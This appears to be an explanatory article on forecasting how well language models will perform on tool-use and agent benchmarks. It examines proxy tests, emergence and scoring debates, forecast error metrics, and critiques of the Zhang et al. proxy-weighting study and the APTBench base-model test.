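# Forecasting how well language models will use tools: the proxy tests and their track record

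## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Tool use means that a language model calls functions, programs, search or other software to complete a task. The model writes a command, search query or edit, and a connected program carries it out. Testing tool use takes working software, many steps per task and a fair amount of computing time, and a model early in its training may fail every task, so developers and researchers try to predict the result. The test whose score they want to predict is the *target benchmark*. A *proxy* is a measurement that they use to predict that score and that takes fewer resources or can be made earlier. Some forecasters instead extend a past trend or ask experts.

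Teams that train models need these forecasts because they must choose data mixtures and training recipes long before they have a finished assistant. Developers also need them to prepare safeguards in time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to basing a model's safeguards on its measured capabilities. If a safeguard takes six months to build, developers need to know that it will be required at least six months before the model is finished.

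### One task, step by step

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on questions like this one: how many users on this computer have a home directory outside the folder /home? The model cannot know the answer in advance, but it has access to a command line on a real Linux system. A run might go as follows.

1. A program called the scaffold sends the model the question, a description of the command line and the format in which to write a command.
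2. The model writes a line of reasoning and a command that prints the system's list of accounts.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the model's text, runs it and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the list and writes a second command, which filters out the accounts under /home and counts the rest. If the command contains a typing error, an error message comes back and the model has to repair it.
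5. The model reads the count and gives it as its answer, which the scaffold compares with the correct number.

An *agent* is a language model run in this loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical task of this kind takes about eight rounds. Changes to the scaffold, such as better prompts, memory or retries, can raise the score of an unchanged model. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*.

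The format in step 1 is strict. A sample prompt in OpenCompass' *T-Eval* (2023), the code for another tool-use test, describes a function that searches Airbnb for properties. The model must reply with a goal, the function's name and its arguments on a single line in JSON, a notation that programs can read, and a reply in prose does not call the function.

A *base model*, which has finished pre-training on text but has not been trained to follow instructions or act, fails at this. It continues documents, so given the question about accounts, it may add five more questions of the same sort. It may also write a sensible command and then make up the computer's output, because commands and their outputs often appear together in ordinary text. It hasn't learned to stop and wait at the markers around each turn. Models learn to answer the request and wait for the real output during post-training,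 the later training with examples and reinforcement learning. Worked examples in the prompt can get a base model through a step or two, but not reliably through a whole task. Even chat models have trouble with this. Liu and colleagues sort failed runs by cause and attribute most wrongly formatted replies and most invalid actions to poor instruction following. A base model's zero on an agent test may therefore be very weak evidence about its reasoning.

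### The target benchmarks

Some tests isolate parts of the loop. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits tool use into six skills: planning, reasoning, retrieving the right tool, understanding its output, following the call format and reviewing the result. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) reports that T-Eval has 23,305 test cases and an average of 5.8 calls per query. *CIBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 234 data analysis tasks in Python. Each task is a chain of questions in a live session, where the model runs code and corrects it using the interpreter's output. CIBench scores the resulting numbers, text and charts.

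AgentBench is broader, with eight environments that include the command line, databases, a card game, a simulated household and web shopping. Its first edition covered 29 models. *AgentBoard* (2024), from the Hong Kong research group HKUST NLP, has nine tasks and 1,013 environments with marked subgoals, so a model that fails halfway through scores differently from one that never starts.

Other tests resemble paid work. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix real issues from large open-source software projects so that automatic checks pass. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises from security competitions. In OSWorld, the model operates a desktop computer and its applications. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, each with eight hours allotted.

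METR, the research organisation behind Kwa and colleagues' paper, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. The team timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, from one-second choices to projects of many hours, estimated the remaining times, and ran models on the same tasks. For each agent they then fitted the curve

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the 50% *time horizon*: the length of task that the agent completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025.

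### Emergence and the scoring objection

There is an old argument that such forecasts cannot work, at least for abilities that small models lack. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Another of their cases shows that a lack of improvement as models grow can mislead forecasters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than chance in the one-shot setting even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective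 might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without a major change in architecture.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability $p$, and $p$ climbs smoothly as models grow. If an answer has $k$ tokens and earns credit only when all are right, accuracy is roughly $p^k$, which stays near zero for much of that climb and then rises sharply. If the same outputs are scored by the number of wrong tokens, about $k(1-p)$, the improvement is steady.

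The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a task needs eight correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right half the time finishes 0.4% of tasks; at 70% per step it finishes 6%, at 90% it finishes 43%, and at 95% it finishes 66%. On a test with 100 tasks, the weakest of these agents would most likely score zero, but a forecaster who could see its individual steps would still have data to forecast from. The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue even of tokens. It also leaves out recovery from mistakes, which matters because the ability to recover can vary between models. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, against 2 of 32 for the later model o1.

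Schaeffer and colleagues supported their algebra with evidence. When they tested GPT-3 models on many more arithmetic problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that in six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer improved while their accuracy was still flat. But they added that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which accuracy would jump.

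The objection does not explain every jump. In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also describe work by Du and colleagues in which jumps on two knowledge tests remained after a switch to smooth scores. They report a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that complicates both accounts. Near the critical size, training runs that differed only in their random starting point split into failures and successes, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size, so a developer who can afford only one large run could get either result.

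It helps to forecast a smooth quantity that underlies the score, such as the success rate per step, but small errors in that quantity can become large when it is converted into the final score. If a task requires eight independent steps to all succeed, a forecaster who puts per-step success at 90% when it is really 95% will underestimate the final score by 23 points.

### Three different questions

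"Will this model be good at using tools?" can mean several things. A training team with five half-trained models often wants to know only *which run will be best*. It needs a forecast that ranks the models correctly, even if the predicted scores are wrong. The team bases this forecast on *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of models partway through training.

Forecasting an unseen model's score means predicting a number. The model may be in training or just released, but the forecaster knows something about it, such as its size, training computation or results on other tests.

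Forecasting *what the best model will score by a given date* is harder, because the forecaster does not know which model that will be. The answer depends on how much companies spend, when they release models and how much effort goes into elicitation. A method can do well on one of these questions and be useless for another, and it is not always clear from a paper which question its method was tested on.

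### Measuring the error

*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line; Spearman's uses only their ranks. A *reversed pair* is two models that the forecast puts in the wrong order. Guessing reverses about half of all pairs. *Root mean square error* (RMSE) measures the typical gap between forecast and result. It is the square root of the average squared gap, so large misses get extra weight.

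Here are four invented models and two forecasts of their scores on an agent benchmark.

| | Actual score | Low forecast | Close forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50 | 30 | 56 |
| Birch | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| Cedar | 70 | 50 | 76 |
| Elm | 80 | 60 | 74 |
| Correlation with actual score | | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Reversed pairs, of 6 | | 0 | 2 |
| RMSE, in points | | 20 | 6 |

The low forecast ranks the four models correctly but puts every score 20 points too low. A training team that wants the best of the four would correctly pick Elm from the low forecast but would pick Cedar from the close one. Suppose instead that a safety policy requires extra protection for any model that scores above 65. The low forecast puts all four models well below 65, but two of them score above it. The close forecast puts all four on the correct side. A constant error is easy to correct once a few results are in, but the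 first model to score above 65 may be one of those results, and the correction would then come too late for that model.

Forecasts stated as probabilities need another check. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if ranges meant to hold the result four times in five do so. A single forecast cannot show this either way. Calibration alone is also cheap, since a forecaster can get it by quoting the long-run average every time. The *Brier score* rewards commitment as well: for a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. (In papers on language models "calibration" often means how well a model judges its own answers, which is a different matter.)

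### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is a correlation among models whose scores are already known. Zhang and colleagues report strong correlations between CIBench and six ordinary tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and coding. But their 24 models range from a small Llama 2 at 19.4 to a GPT-4 at 75.5, and almost any sensible test would separate those two. The correlations don't show whether the ordinary tests could separate Qwen-72B at 65.1 from Llama-3-70B at 65.5, which is closer to the question a developer faces.

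A *backtest* is better. The researcher hides some past results, fits the method on the rest and predicts the hidden ones. How much this proves depends on which results were hidden. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Ye and colleagues trained a small network on records of BIG-Bench results. With records held out at random, the network explained over 95% of the variation in scores. It was less accurate when they held out whole combinations of model family and task, which is closer to predicting a new model's scores. A backtest can also mislead because researchers usually know the hidden results already, and they can try several methods or cut-off dates and publish the one that worked.

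A *prospective forecast*, published before the result exists, rules that out. It still needs checkable terms, because a benchmark or its scaffold may change in the meantime, and one success may be luck. Kwa and colleagues made such a forecast in 2025 when they "naively" extended their trend to a time horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

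## Can ordinary tests taken during training show which model will use tools best?

A half-trained model fails almost every agent task, but it can answer multiple-choice questions. If scores on such ordinary tests predicted a model's eventual skill at tool use, a team could start several training runs, test each one early and stop the weak ones. Bo-Wen Zhang, Yan Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, propose a way to choose the test and try it on models they trained from scratch. (A different Zhang led the work on CIBench.) An earlier preprint version, *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (2024), covers fewer models but includes raw scores that the later paper omits.

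The method ranks models by a weighted sum of their early scores on ordinary tests. It uses tests whose scores correlate with tool-use performance among finished models and are stable on small models.

### Finding tests that go along with tool use

The team started with a table of scores on 42 ordinary tests for 17 published chat models and their base versions, including models from the Llama 2, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Most of these scores come from public leaderboards. The team ran T-Eval itself, and only on the chat models, because the test takes the form of a conversation.

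A score of 60 may be poor on one test and excellent on another, so the team normalises the table twice. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of model $i$ on test $j$. The first step compares each model with the other models on the same test:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of test $j$ across models. The second step compares each result with the same model's other results:

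$$z'_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m_i}{d_i}$$

where $m_i$ and $d_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of model $i$'s own row.

The second step removes differences in general strength between models and leaves only each model's relative strengths across the tests. Suppose a strong model has first-step values of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on three tests, and a weak model has −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. After the second step, both have 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Removing the difference in general strength addresses the weakness of the CIBench correlations, which mixed very weak and very strong models.

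*Alignment* is the correlation between a test's column in this table and the T-Eval column. Bo-Wen Zhang and colleagues considered Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. To choose among the three measures, the team repeatedly picked a few models at random, recalculated the correlations and noted the ten best-aligned tests. A good measure should pick nearly the same ten tests each time.

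Kendall's tau did best in nearly every setting, though often narrowly. Across 25 draws of ten models each, its top ten tests shared 58% with the top ten from all the models, compared with 50% for Pearson's correlation. But any two of those draws shared, on average, slightly fewer than half of their top ten tests. Two lists of ten chosen at random from the 42 tests would share about 24%, so the alignment scores are informative, but which tests look best depends a good deal on which models are in the table.

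(The 2026 paper also concludes from this exercise that 15 well-chosen tests often work better than 35. In the preprint, the same numbers appear against 15 and 35 *rounds of sampling*, which would tell us nothing about how many tests to use.)

Alignment ranged from about −0.5 to 0.7. Reasoning and problem-solving tests made up most of the top ten, including HumanEval (writing short Python functions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and several collections of exam questions. LAMBADA, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, ranked near the bottom. The ranking is plausible, since T-Eval also requires planning and several steps of reasoning.

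### Why the best-aligned tests drop out

HumanEval and GSM8K are of little use early in training because the model can hardly write a working program or finish a calculation yet. Its scores stay near zero or fluctuate, which is the problem the proxies were supposed to avoid. The team therefore chose six multiple-choice tests. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each given answer and counts the highest as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Of the six, only CMMLU and C3 are among the well-aligned tests named in the paper's discussion.

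The next check is *consistency*. The team trained two groups of small models with 1.8 billion parameters. Five models each learned from 100 billion tokens of a different source, such as web pages, books or program code. Three others each learned from 30 billion tokens of one web collection, shuffled differently. The consistency of a test is

$$\text{consist}_j = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}(j)}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}(j)}$$

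that is, the variance of its scores in the first group divided by the variance in the second. On C3, scores ran from 26.4 to 46.5 across the five sources but only from 30.4 to 32.3 across the three shuffles, which gives a high ratio. Such a test responds to what the model has read much more than to luck.

The preprint prints the score of every small model, so anyone can redo the division. The last column below does that.

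| Test | What the model does | Score of a 1.8B model after 3.6 trillion tokens | Consistency as printed in 2026 | Consistency recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Answers questions on Chinese texts and dialogues | 49.0 | 57.2 | 60 |
| CHID | Picks the Chinese idiom that fills a gap | 79.5 | 51.2 | 50 |
| CMMLU | Answers Chinese exam questions | 25.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| RTE | Judges whether one English sentence follows from another | 53.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
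| CMNLI | Judges whether a Chinese sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 32.6 | 2.9 | 67 |
| OCNLI | Does the same with other Chinese sentences | 36.8 | 0.9 | 31 |

Four of the six ratios roughly agree, but those for CMNLI and OCNLI do not. These two tests are the noisiest in the published figures, and Bo-Wen Zhang and colleagues comment on how sensitive they are to disturbances in training. But CMNLI is the steadiest of the six tests in the raw scores.

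A bigger problem is that, even after all 3.6 trillion tokens, this model scores at or close to guessing level on four of its six proxies. Blind guessing earns 25% on CMMLU, which has four options per question, 50% on RTE, which has two, and about 33% on CMNLI and OCNLI, which have three. A consistency ratio does not reveal this, because a model that guesses can still come to favour one option over another, and its score then shifts a little with its training data. CMMLU's ratio is a respectable 10.8, yet its scores all lay between 24.5 and 26.1. For models of this size, C3 and CHID must be providing most of the real information.

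### The weighted sum

Tests that fall below a minimum alignment or a minimum consistency drop out. The rest get the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\text{align}_j \cdot f(\text{consist}_j)}{\sum_k \text{align}_k \cdot f(\text{consist}_k)}$$

where $f$ squeezes the consistency ratio into the range from 0 to 1 so that one huge ratio cannot swamp everything else. The forecast for training run $i$ is then

$$F_i = \sum_j w_j\, g_{ij}$$

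with $g_{ij}$ the run's score on test $j$ at the early checkpoint. The run with the highest $F_i$ should turn out best at using tools.

The paper gives the S-shaped sigmoid as an example of $f$. The standard sigmoid turns a ratio of 57 into 1.00, a ratio of 4.9 into 0.99, and OCNLI's printed 0.88 into 0.71. Consistency would then hardly affect any weight except OCNLI's. The paper does not print the thresholds or the final weights, so readers cannot recompute the forecasts exactly.

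Weighting the tests can still change which model ranks higher. The preprint includes two finished 1.8B models that differ only in how their learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) fell towards the end. The model that did worse on T-Eval has the higher plain average across the six tests, 46.12 against 45.96. The weighted scores rank the two correctly, with 47.69 for the worse model and 47.91 for the better one. The plain average gets the order wrong mainly because of RTE, a test on which random guessing would score 50. The worse model scores 53.4 on it and the better one 49.1.

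The abstract mentions "bounded extrapolation guarantees", but the theory section does not prove a bound. It assumes that each early proxy score is a multiple of the final tool-use score plus random noise, and that proxy scores climb in proportion to the logarithm of the training tokens. Under those assumptions, it makes sense to give the less noisy tests more weight. In the experiment, however, all six of the 1.8B models' proxy scores fell slightly between 3.2 and 3.6 trillion tokens.

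### Six training set-ups at two sizes

For the main test, Bo-Wen Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens each. At each size they used six set-ups, made by crossing two learning-rate schedules with three ways of selecting the training text. One schedule, cosine decay, lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve. The other adds a final stretch, called annealing, in which the rate falls in a straight line. The data pipelines were:

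- perplexity filtering, which keeps text from sources that an existing language model finds easy to predict
- multi-criteria filtering, which screens text for safety and educational value
- diversified filtering, which applies the same screens and then balances the sources.

The team ran the proxy tests after 0.5, 2.4, 3.2 and 3.6 trillion tokens of training. It then fine-tuned the models on a public set of function-calling examples using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The team ran T-Eval and CIBench only after this fine-tuning. Before it, the models had negligible ability to use tools.

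Six set-ups make 15 pairs, and a random order reverses 7.5 of them on average. The table gives the number of reversed pairs.

| Forecast from | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies at 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Proxies at 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Proxies at 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxies at 3.6 trillion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
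| Same, without alignment | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Same, without consistency | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain average of proxy tests | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Scaling-law extrapolation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The results at 3.6 trillion tokens are good, given that only one of the 720 possible orders of six models has no reversed pairs and only six have one or none. The results are also good on CIBench, although the weights came from T-Eval alone. Removing either alignment or consistency makes the results worse in every column.

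The comparison with perplexity and scaling laws is less impressive than it looks, because perplexity may be an easy baseline to beat. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. It does worse than chance in three columns, which suggests a systematic error. One possible cause is the perplexity filter, which selects easily predicted text and so may lower a model's perplexity without making it better at using tools. In the preprint, the model trained on such text had a perplexity of 3.55 at half a trillion tokens, against 3.98 and 4.03 for the other pipelines, but was the worst of the three at using tools.

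The scaling-law forecast, which projects a trend in earlier results forward, does worse than chance in all four columns, so reversing its ranking would have given better predictions. The paper says little about how the forecast was fitted, so it is hard to tell whether scaling laws in general fail here or only this version does.

Separate evidence also suggests that perplexity is a poor guide. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text (the logarithm of perplexity) and compared the order with results on six hard tests of mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming. The average Spearman correlation was only 0.36. However, none of the tests involved tools, and the study compared models from different families, which is a different problem from choosing among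 sister runs.

### The first row by hand

At 0.5 trillion tokens, the forecast for the 1.8B models has five reversed pairs on T-Eval. These are the scores behind that figure.

| Set-up | Proxy score at 0.5 trillion | Final T-Eval score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, perplexity filter | 45.01 | 21.90 |
| Cosine, multi-criteria filter | 45.40 | 22.30 |
| Cosine, diversified filter | 45.57 | 22.76 |
| Annealed, perplexity filter | 45.01 | 22.35 |
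| Annealed, multi-criteria filter | 45.40 | 23.20 |
| Annealed, diversified filter | 45.57 | 23.86 |

Each dataset has exactly the same proxy scores under both schedules, so the three pairs that differ only in schedule are ties, which the authors count as reversed. The proxies rank ten of the other 12 pairs correctly. They wrongly place the cosine model with multi-criteria data above the annealed model with perplexity-filtered data, which beat it by 0.05 points, and the cosine model with diversified data above the annealed model with multi-criteria data, which beat it by 0.44 points.

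The ties occur because, according to the preprint, annealing began at 2.6 trillion tokens. At 0.5 and 2.4 trillion, the two schedules had not yet diverged, so no test could have told them apart. At that stage, the forecast covers only three distinct models.

The proxy tests rank the three data pipelines well. For the 7B models, all three pairs counted as reversals are ties on T-Eval and CIBench, and the proxies get the other 12 pairs right. With 14% of the training done, they ranked the multi-criteria pipeline first, the diversified one second and the perplexity filter last, which matched the later results on both benchmarks under both schedules. At 1.8B they ranked the diversified pipeline first, which was also correct on T-Eval. The best data for the small model were therefore not the best for the large one. A team that chose its pipeline from finished 1.8B models would have chosen wrongly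 for 7B, while the proxy scores from the early 7B checkpoint would have led it to the right choice. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that ordinary tests can help early in training.

But the evidence is limited. Random guessing would put three pipelines in the right order one time in six, and would do so at both model sizes one time in 36. The 1.8B result is also shaky. At this checkpoint, the diversified pipeline's biggest advantage over the multi-criteria one is on OCNLI, where it scores 35.1 against 30.0 and random guessing would score 33. On C3, a more informative test for models this small, the diversified pipeline is 2.1 points behind.

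### How long before?

According to the abstract on the journal's site, the method can rank tool-use ability "long before it arises". But the best rankings come at 3.2 and 3.6 trillion tokens, when pre-training is 89% and 100% complete. A forecast is not worth much by then, because a team that has already paid for the pre-training can fine-tune each model and measure its tool use directly. The pre-training used 480 H100 processors, while the fine-tuning was light and the tool-use tests ran on a server with eight older A100s.

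Tool use could also be tested much earlier in training. The preprint reports T-Eval scores for the three pipelines' models when they were fine-tuned after only 0.5 trillion tokens: 15.5 for the perplexity filter, 17.4 for the multi-criteria filter and 17.0 for the diversified one. By the end of training with the cosine schedule, the same pipelines reached 21.9, 22.3 and 22.8. The models therefore had about three quarters of their final scores after a seventh of the training. These figures look more like gradual growth that stays hidden until fine-tuning than like the ability Bo-Wen Zhang and colleagues describe, which appears abruptly once training crosses a threshold.

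The obvious alternative to the proxies is to test tool use directly early in training, but the 2026 paper leaves this out of its comparison. The proxies did better on this small sample. The direct test at 0.5 trillion tokens put the multi-criteria pipeline 0.4 points above the diversified one, but the diversified one scored higher in the final results. One pair with such a small gap can't settle whether the proxies predict tool use better than an early direct test.

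Small gaps between models are a problem throughout. The smallest difference between neighbours in the final 1.8B ranking is 0.05 points on T-Eval and 0.02 on CIBench. The proxies' perfect score at 3.6 trillion tokens depends on one model scoring 47.72 and another 47.69; at 3.2 trillion the same two scored 47.76 and 47.77, and the pair counted as reversed. The authors report no repeat runs, so it is unknown whether the order would hold in a second training run with a different random start. Among their three small models that differed only in shuffling, the plain average of the six tests was 33.6, 33.7 and 34.3, a spread of 0.7 points from chance alone. By comparison, all six set-ups at 1.8B lie within 1.4 points of one another. The shuffled models had seen only 30 billion tokens, and longer runs may well be steadier, but differences of a few hundredths of a point are surely noise.

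The method also doesn't predict how good a model will be. Among the finished 1.8B models, one extra point of proxy score goes with about 1.4 points on T-Eval. The 7B models average 4.5 proxy points more, so extending that line would put them at about 29 on T-Eval, but they scored 58. A team could use the proxies to choose a data pipeline, but not to reliably predict whether a model will reach a given level of ability.

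### What changed between the preprint and the paper

The preprint tests five models on T-Eval only and finds one reversed pair in ten, against four for perplexity. That sounds much like the later result, but the five models were not at the same stage. Three had trained on 0.5 trillion tokens and two on 3.6 trillion, so six of the ten pairs set a young model against a finished one. Almost any test that improves with training would get those right. Among the four fair pairs, the proxies got three. (The preprint gives the model's size as 18 billion parameters, but the scores are identical to those of the 1.8B models in the later paper.)

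The 2026 paper fixes this by scoring all the finished models the same way, and it adds the 7B models and CIBench. The 1.8B results are still not an entirely fresh test. In the preprint, the authors tried three versions of the method, using scores from chat models, base models or a mixture. The versions reversed two, four and one of the ten pairs. The best version produced exactly the proxy scores that the later paper reports for the same models, so the authors had already seen how it performed on some of the 1.8B models before they presented the larger experiment. The 7B results are the better test of whether the method carries over to new models, because none of them appear in the preprint.

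No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Berti and colleagues describe the method in their survey as an empirical basis for predicting which skills will emerge, but they don't test it. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) cites the preprint. A more convincing trial would need many more recipes. DataDecide, which Patel and colleagues used for part of their work, would be suitable because it has models trained on 25 different collections of text, compared with the three pipelines Bo-Wen Zhang's team had. Those 25 collections make 300 pairs. So far that work has predicted results only on ordinary tests, not on tool use.

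### When the data change partway through

The method assumes that the data mixture and other settings stay the same from the early checkpoint to the end of training. The annealed runs don't fully meet this assumption, and many developers violate it outright by saving their best or most specialised data for the last stages.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, give an example from a 30-billion-parameter model that they trained in five stages. They tested the base model on real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified by having it continue a record of an agent's work. A stronger model had produced the first three steps. For comparison, they averaged the base model's scores on many ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. The table shows the change in points over the last third of each stage.

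| Stage | Software repairs solved | Average of ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1: general text | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2: cleaner text with questions and instructions | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3: first agent transcripts, longer context | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4: more transcripts, still longer context | +1.10 | −0.13 |

A team watching only the ordinary average would have thought that the model was improving in stage 2 and standing still in stage 3, when the reverse was closer to the truth for agent work. Stage 2 contained the kind of data that raise scores on question-and-answer tests. Over the whole of stage 3, the share of repairs solved went from 10% to 27%, and no exam given in stage 2 could have anticipated transcripts that the model had not yet seen. (The longer context came in at the same time, so the transcripts may not deserve all the credit.)

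Qin and colleagues followed one model through training rather than comparing models trained on different recipes. They also used a broad average of tests, where Bo-Wen Zhang's team would have picked and weighted a few, and a selected set might have tracked software repair better. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about using early test scores to choose between two runs when only one will later train on agent transcripts. Early scores measure only what the models have learned so far, and Qin's model gained most of its skill at repairing software later.

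## Can a cheap purpose-built test stand in for a full agent benchmark?

If ordinary exams miss what a model learns from agent transcripts, a team can write exam questions from the transcripts. A base model can't carry out a whole software repair, but it may be able to pick the sensible next step from a list. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a test of this kind, designed to check a base model's potential as an agent before post-training begins.

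### How a transcript becomes a question

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug in a software project. Its transcript contains its thoughts, its commands and the computer's output. Qin, Xi and colleagues turn this transcript into a multiple-choice question as follows.

1. They keep only runs that succeeded, and cut the transcript off partway.
2. Everything before the cut becomes the question, including the bug report and the output of earlier commands.
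3. The agent's next thought becomes the right answer. In their example, the agent plans to rerun the script that reproduces the bug, to see whether its change worked.
4. Thoughts from later in the same run become the wrong answers. One in the example is to make a method called `estimate_type` return correct integers. Another is to look for other tests that the change might affect.
5. The prompt gives three solved questions and then the new one, and it breaks off just after an opening bracket, where the letter of the answer belongs.

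The open bracket gets around the base model's trouble with instructions, because the natural way to continue the text is with a letter.

In other questions, the model writes the next command and gets credit only for an exact match. In questions about where a bug is, the right answer is the stretch of code that the official fix changed, and the three wrong answers are stretches that overlap it. Questions about installing a project's software are based on the project's own instructions. A language model introduces errors into the correct list of steps, for example by moving one ahead of a step it depends on, and the tested model has to pick the correct list. The web research questions include choosing the next search, choosing the best of several reports and finding the statements that a web page supports. APTBench has 3,727 software questions and 2,255 research questions.

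Some questions have answers that even a good agent could not work out. In one published example, the prompt contains an outline of an installation and six commands already run, the last two of which install omegaconf and PyYAML. The expected next command installs requests, a package not mentioned in the outline or the earlier commands, and the prompt does not include the project's code. The best of the 14 base models in the study matched 43% of the commands in this part of the test, and it is hard to know how much higher a perfect agent could score.

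### Agreement with SWE-bench Verified

APTBench tests whether its scores predict agent work by comparing base models' APTBench scores with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. It makes the same comparison for three ordinary tests: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), EvalPlus (short Python functions) and GSM8K.

The ordinary tests correlated only weakly with SWE-bench Verified. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92. Yet the three finished models were about equally good at software repair. Qin, Xi and colleagues report a much stronger positive correlation for both halves of APTBench.

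This is encouraging, but it is based on few models. The comparison with ordinary tests uses 12 models, and only six are among the 14 with APTBench scores, partly because some developers never released their base models. The two sets of correlations come from different groups of models, which may explain part of the gap between them. Small groups also give imprecise correlations. For a correlation of 0.9 across six models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.99.

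The ordinary tests' poor results call for the same caution. Most of the correlations between ordinary and agent tests in the paper's appendix are negative. Being better at mathematics presumably doesn't make a model worse at fixing software, so some of these results probably reflect the small, narrow sample of models.

Some 1,575 of the software questions, or 42%, also come from SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same collection of issues as the target benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A model that read those projects' repairs during pre-training could do well on both without being a better agent. The research questions don't have this problem, which makes their correlation with SWE-bench Verified more interesting. But software repair is a strange thing to check a web research test against. The team used it because it found no widely adopted benchmark for research agents. The correlation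 may mean that the research questions measure general strength, or exposure to agent data in training, more than any skill particular to research.

All of this is the weakest grade of evidence, because the team did not fit a forecast on some models and test it on others.

### One model that the test gets wrong

The correlation rose when Qin, Xi and colleagues removed the questions with very long contexts. Their published scores show one likely reason. The last column of the table below leaves out the two long parts of the software test, in which the model chooses the next plan or writes the next command partway through a bug repair.

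| Base model | Software score, all eight parts | Without the two long parts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 52.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40.3 | 48.1 |

GLM-4.5 comes eighth on the full test, behind a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, although its finished version was in the top group on SWE-bench Verified. It scored exactly zero on writing the next command in a long transcript, where a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 18%. But it had the highest score on the short installation commands, so a fault in formatting or in handling long inputs seems a more likely explanation for the zero than a complete lack of the skill.

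Leaving out the long parts of the test moves GLM-4.5 up to fifth. But the team tried this after seeing the SWE-bench results, so the higher correlation is partly due to hindsight. Real agents also have to work from long transcripts, and a test without them may fail to identify models that can't.

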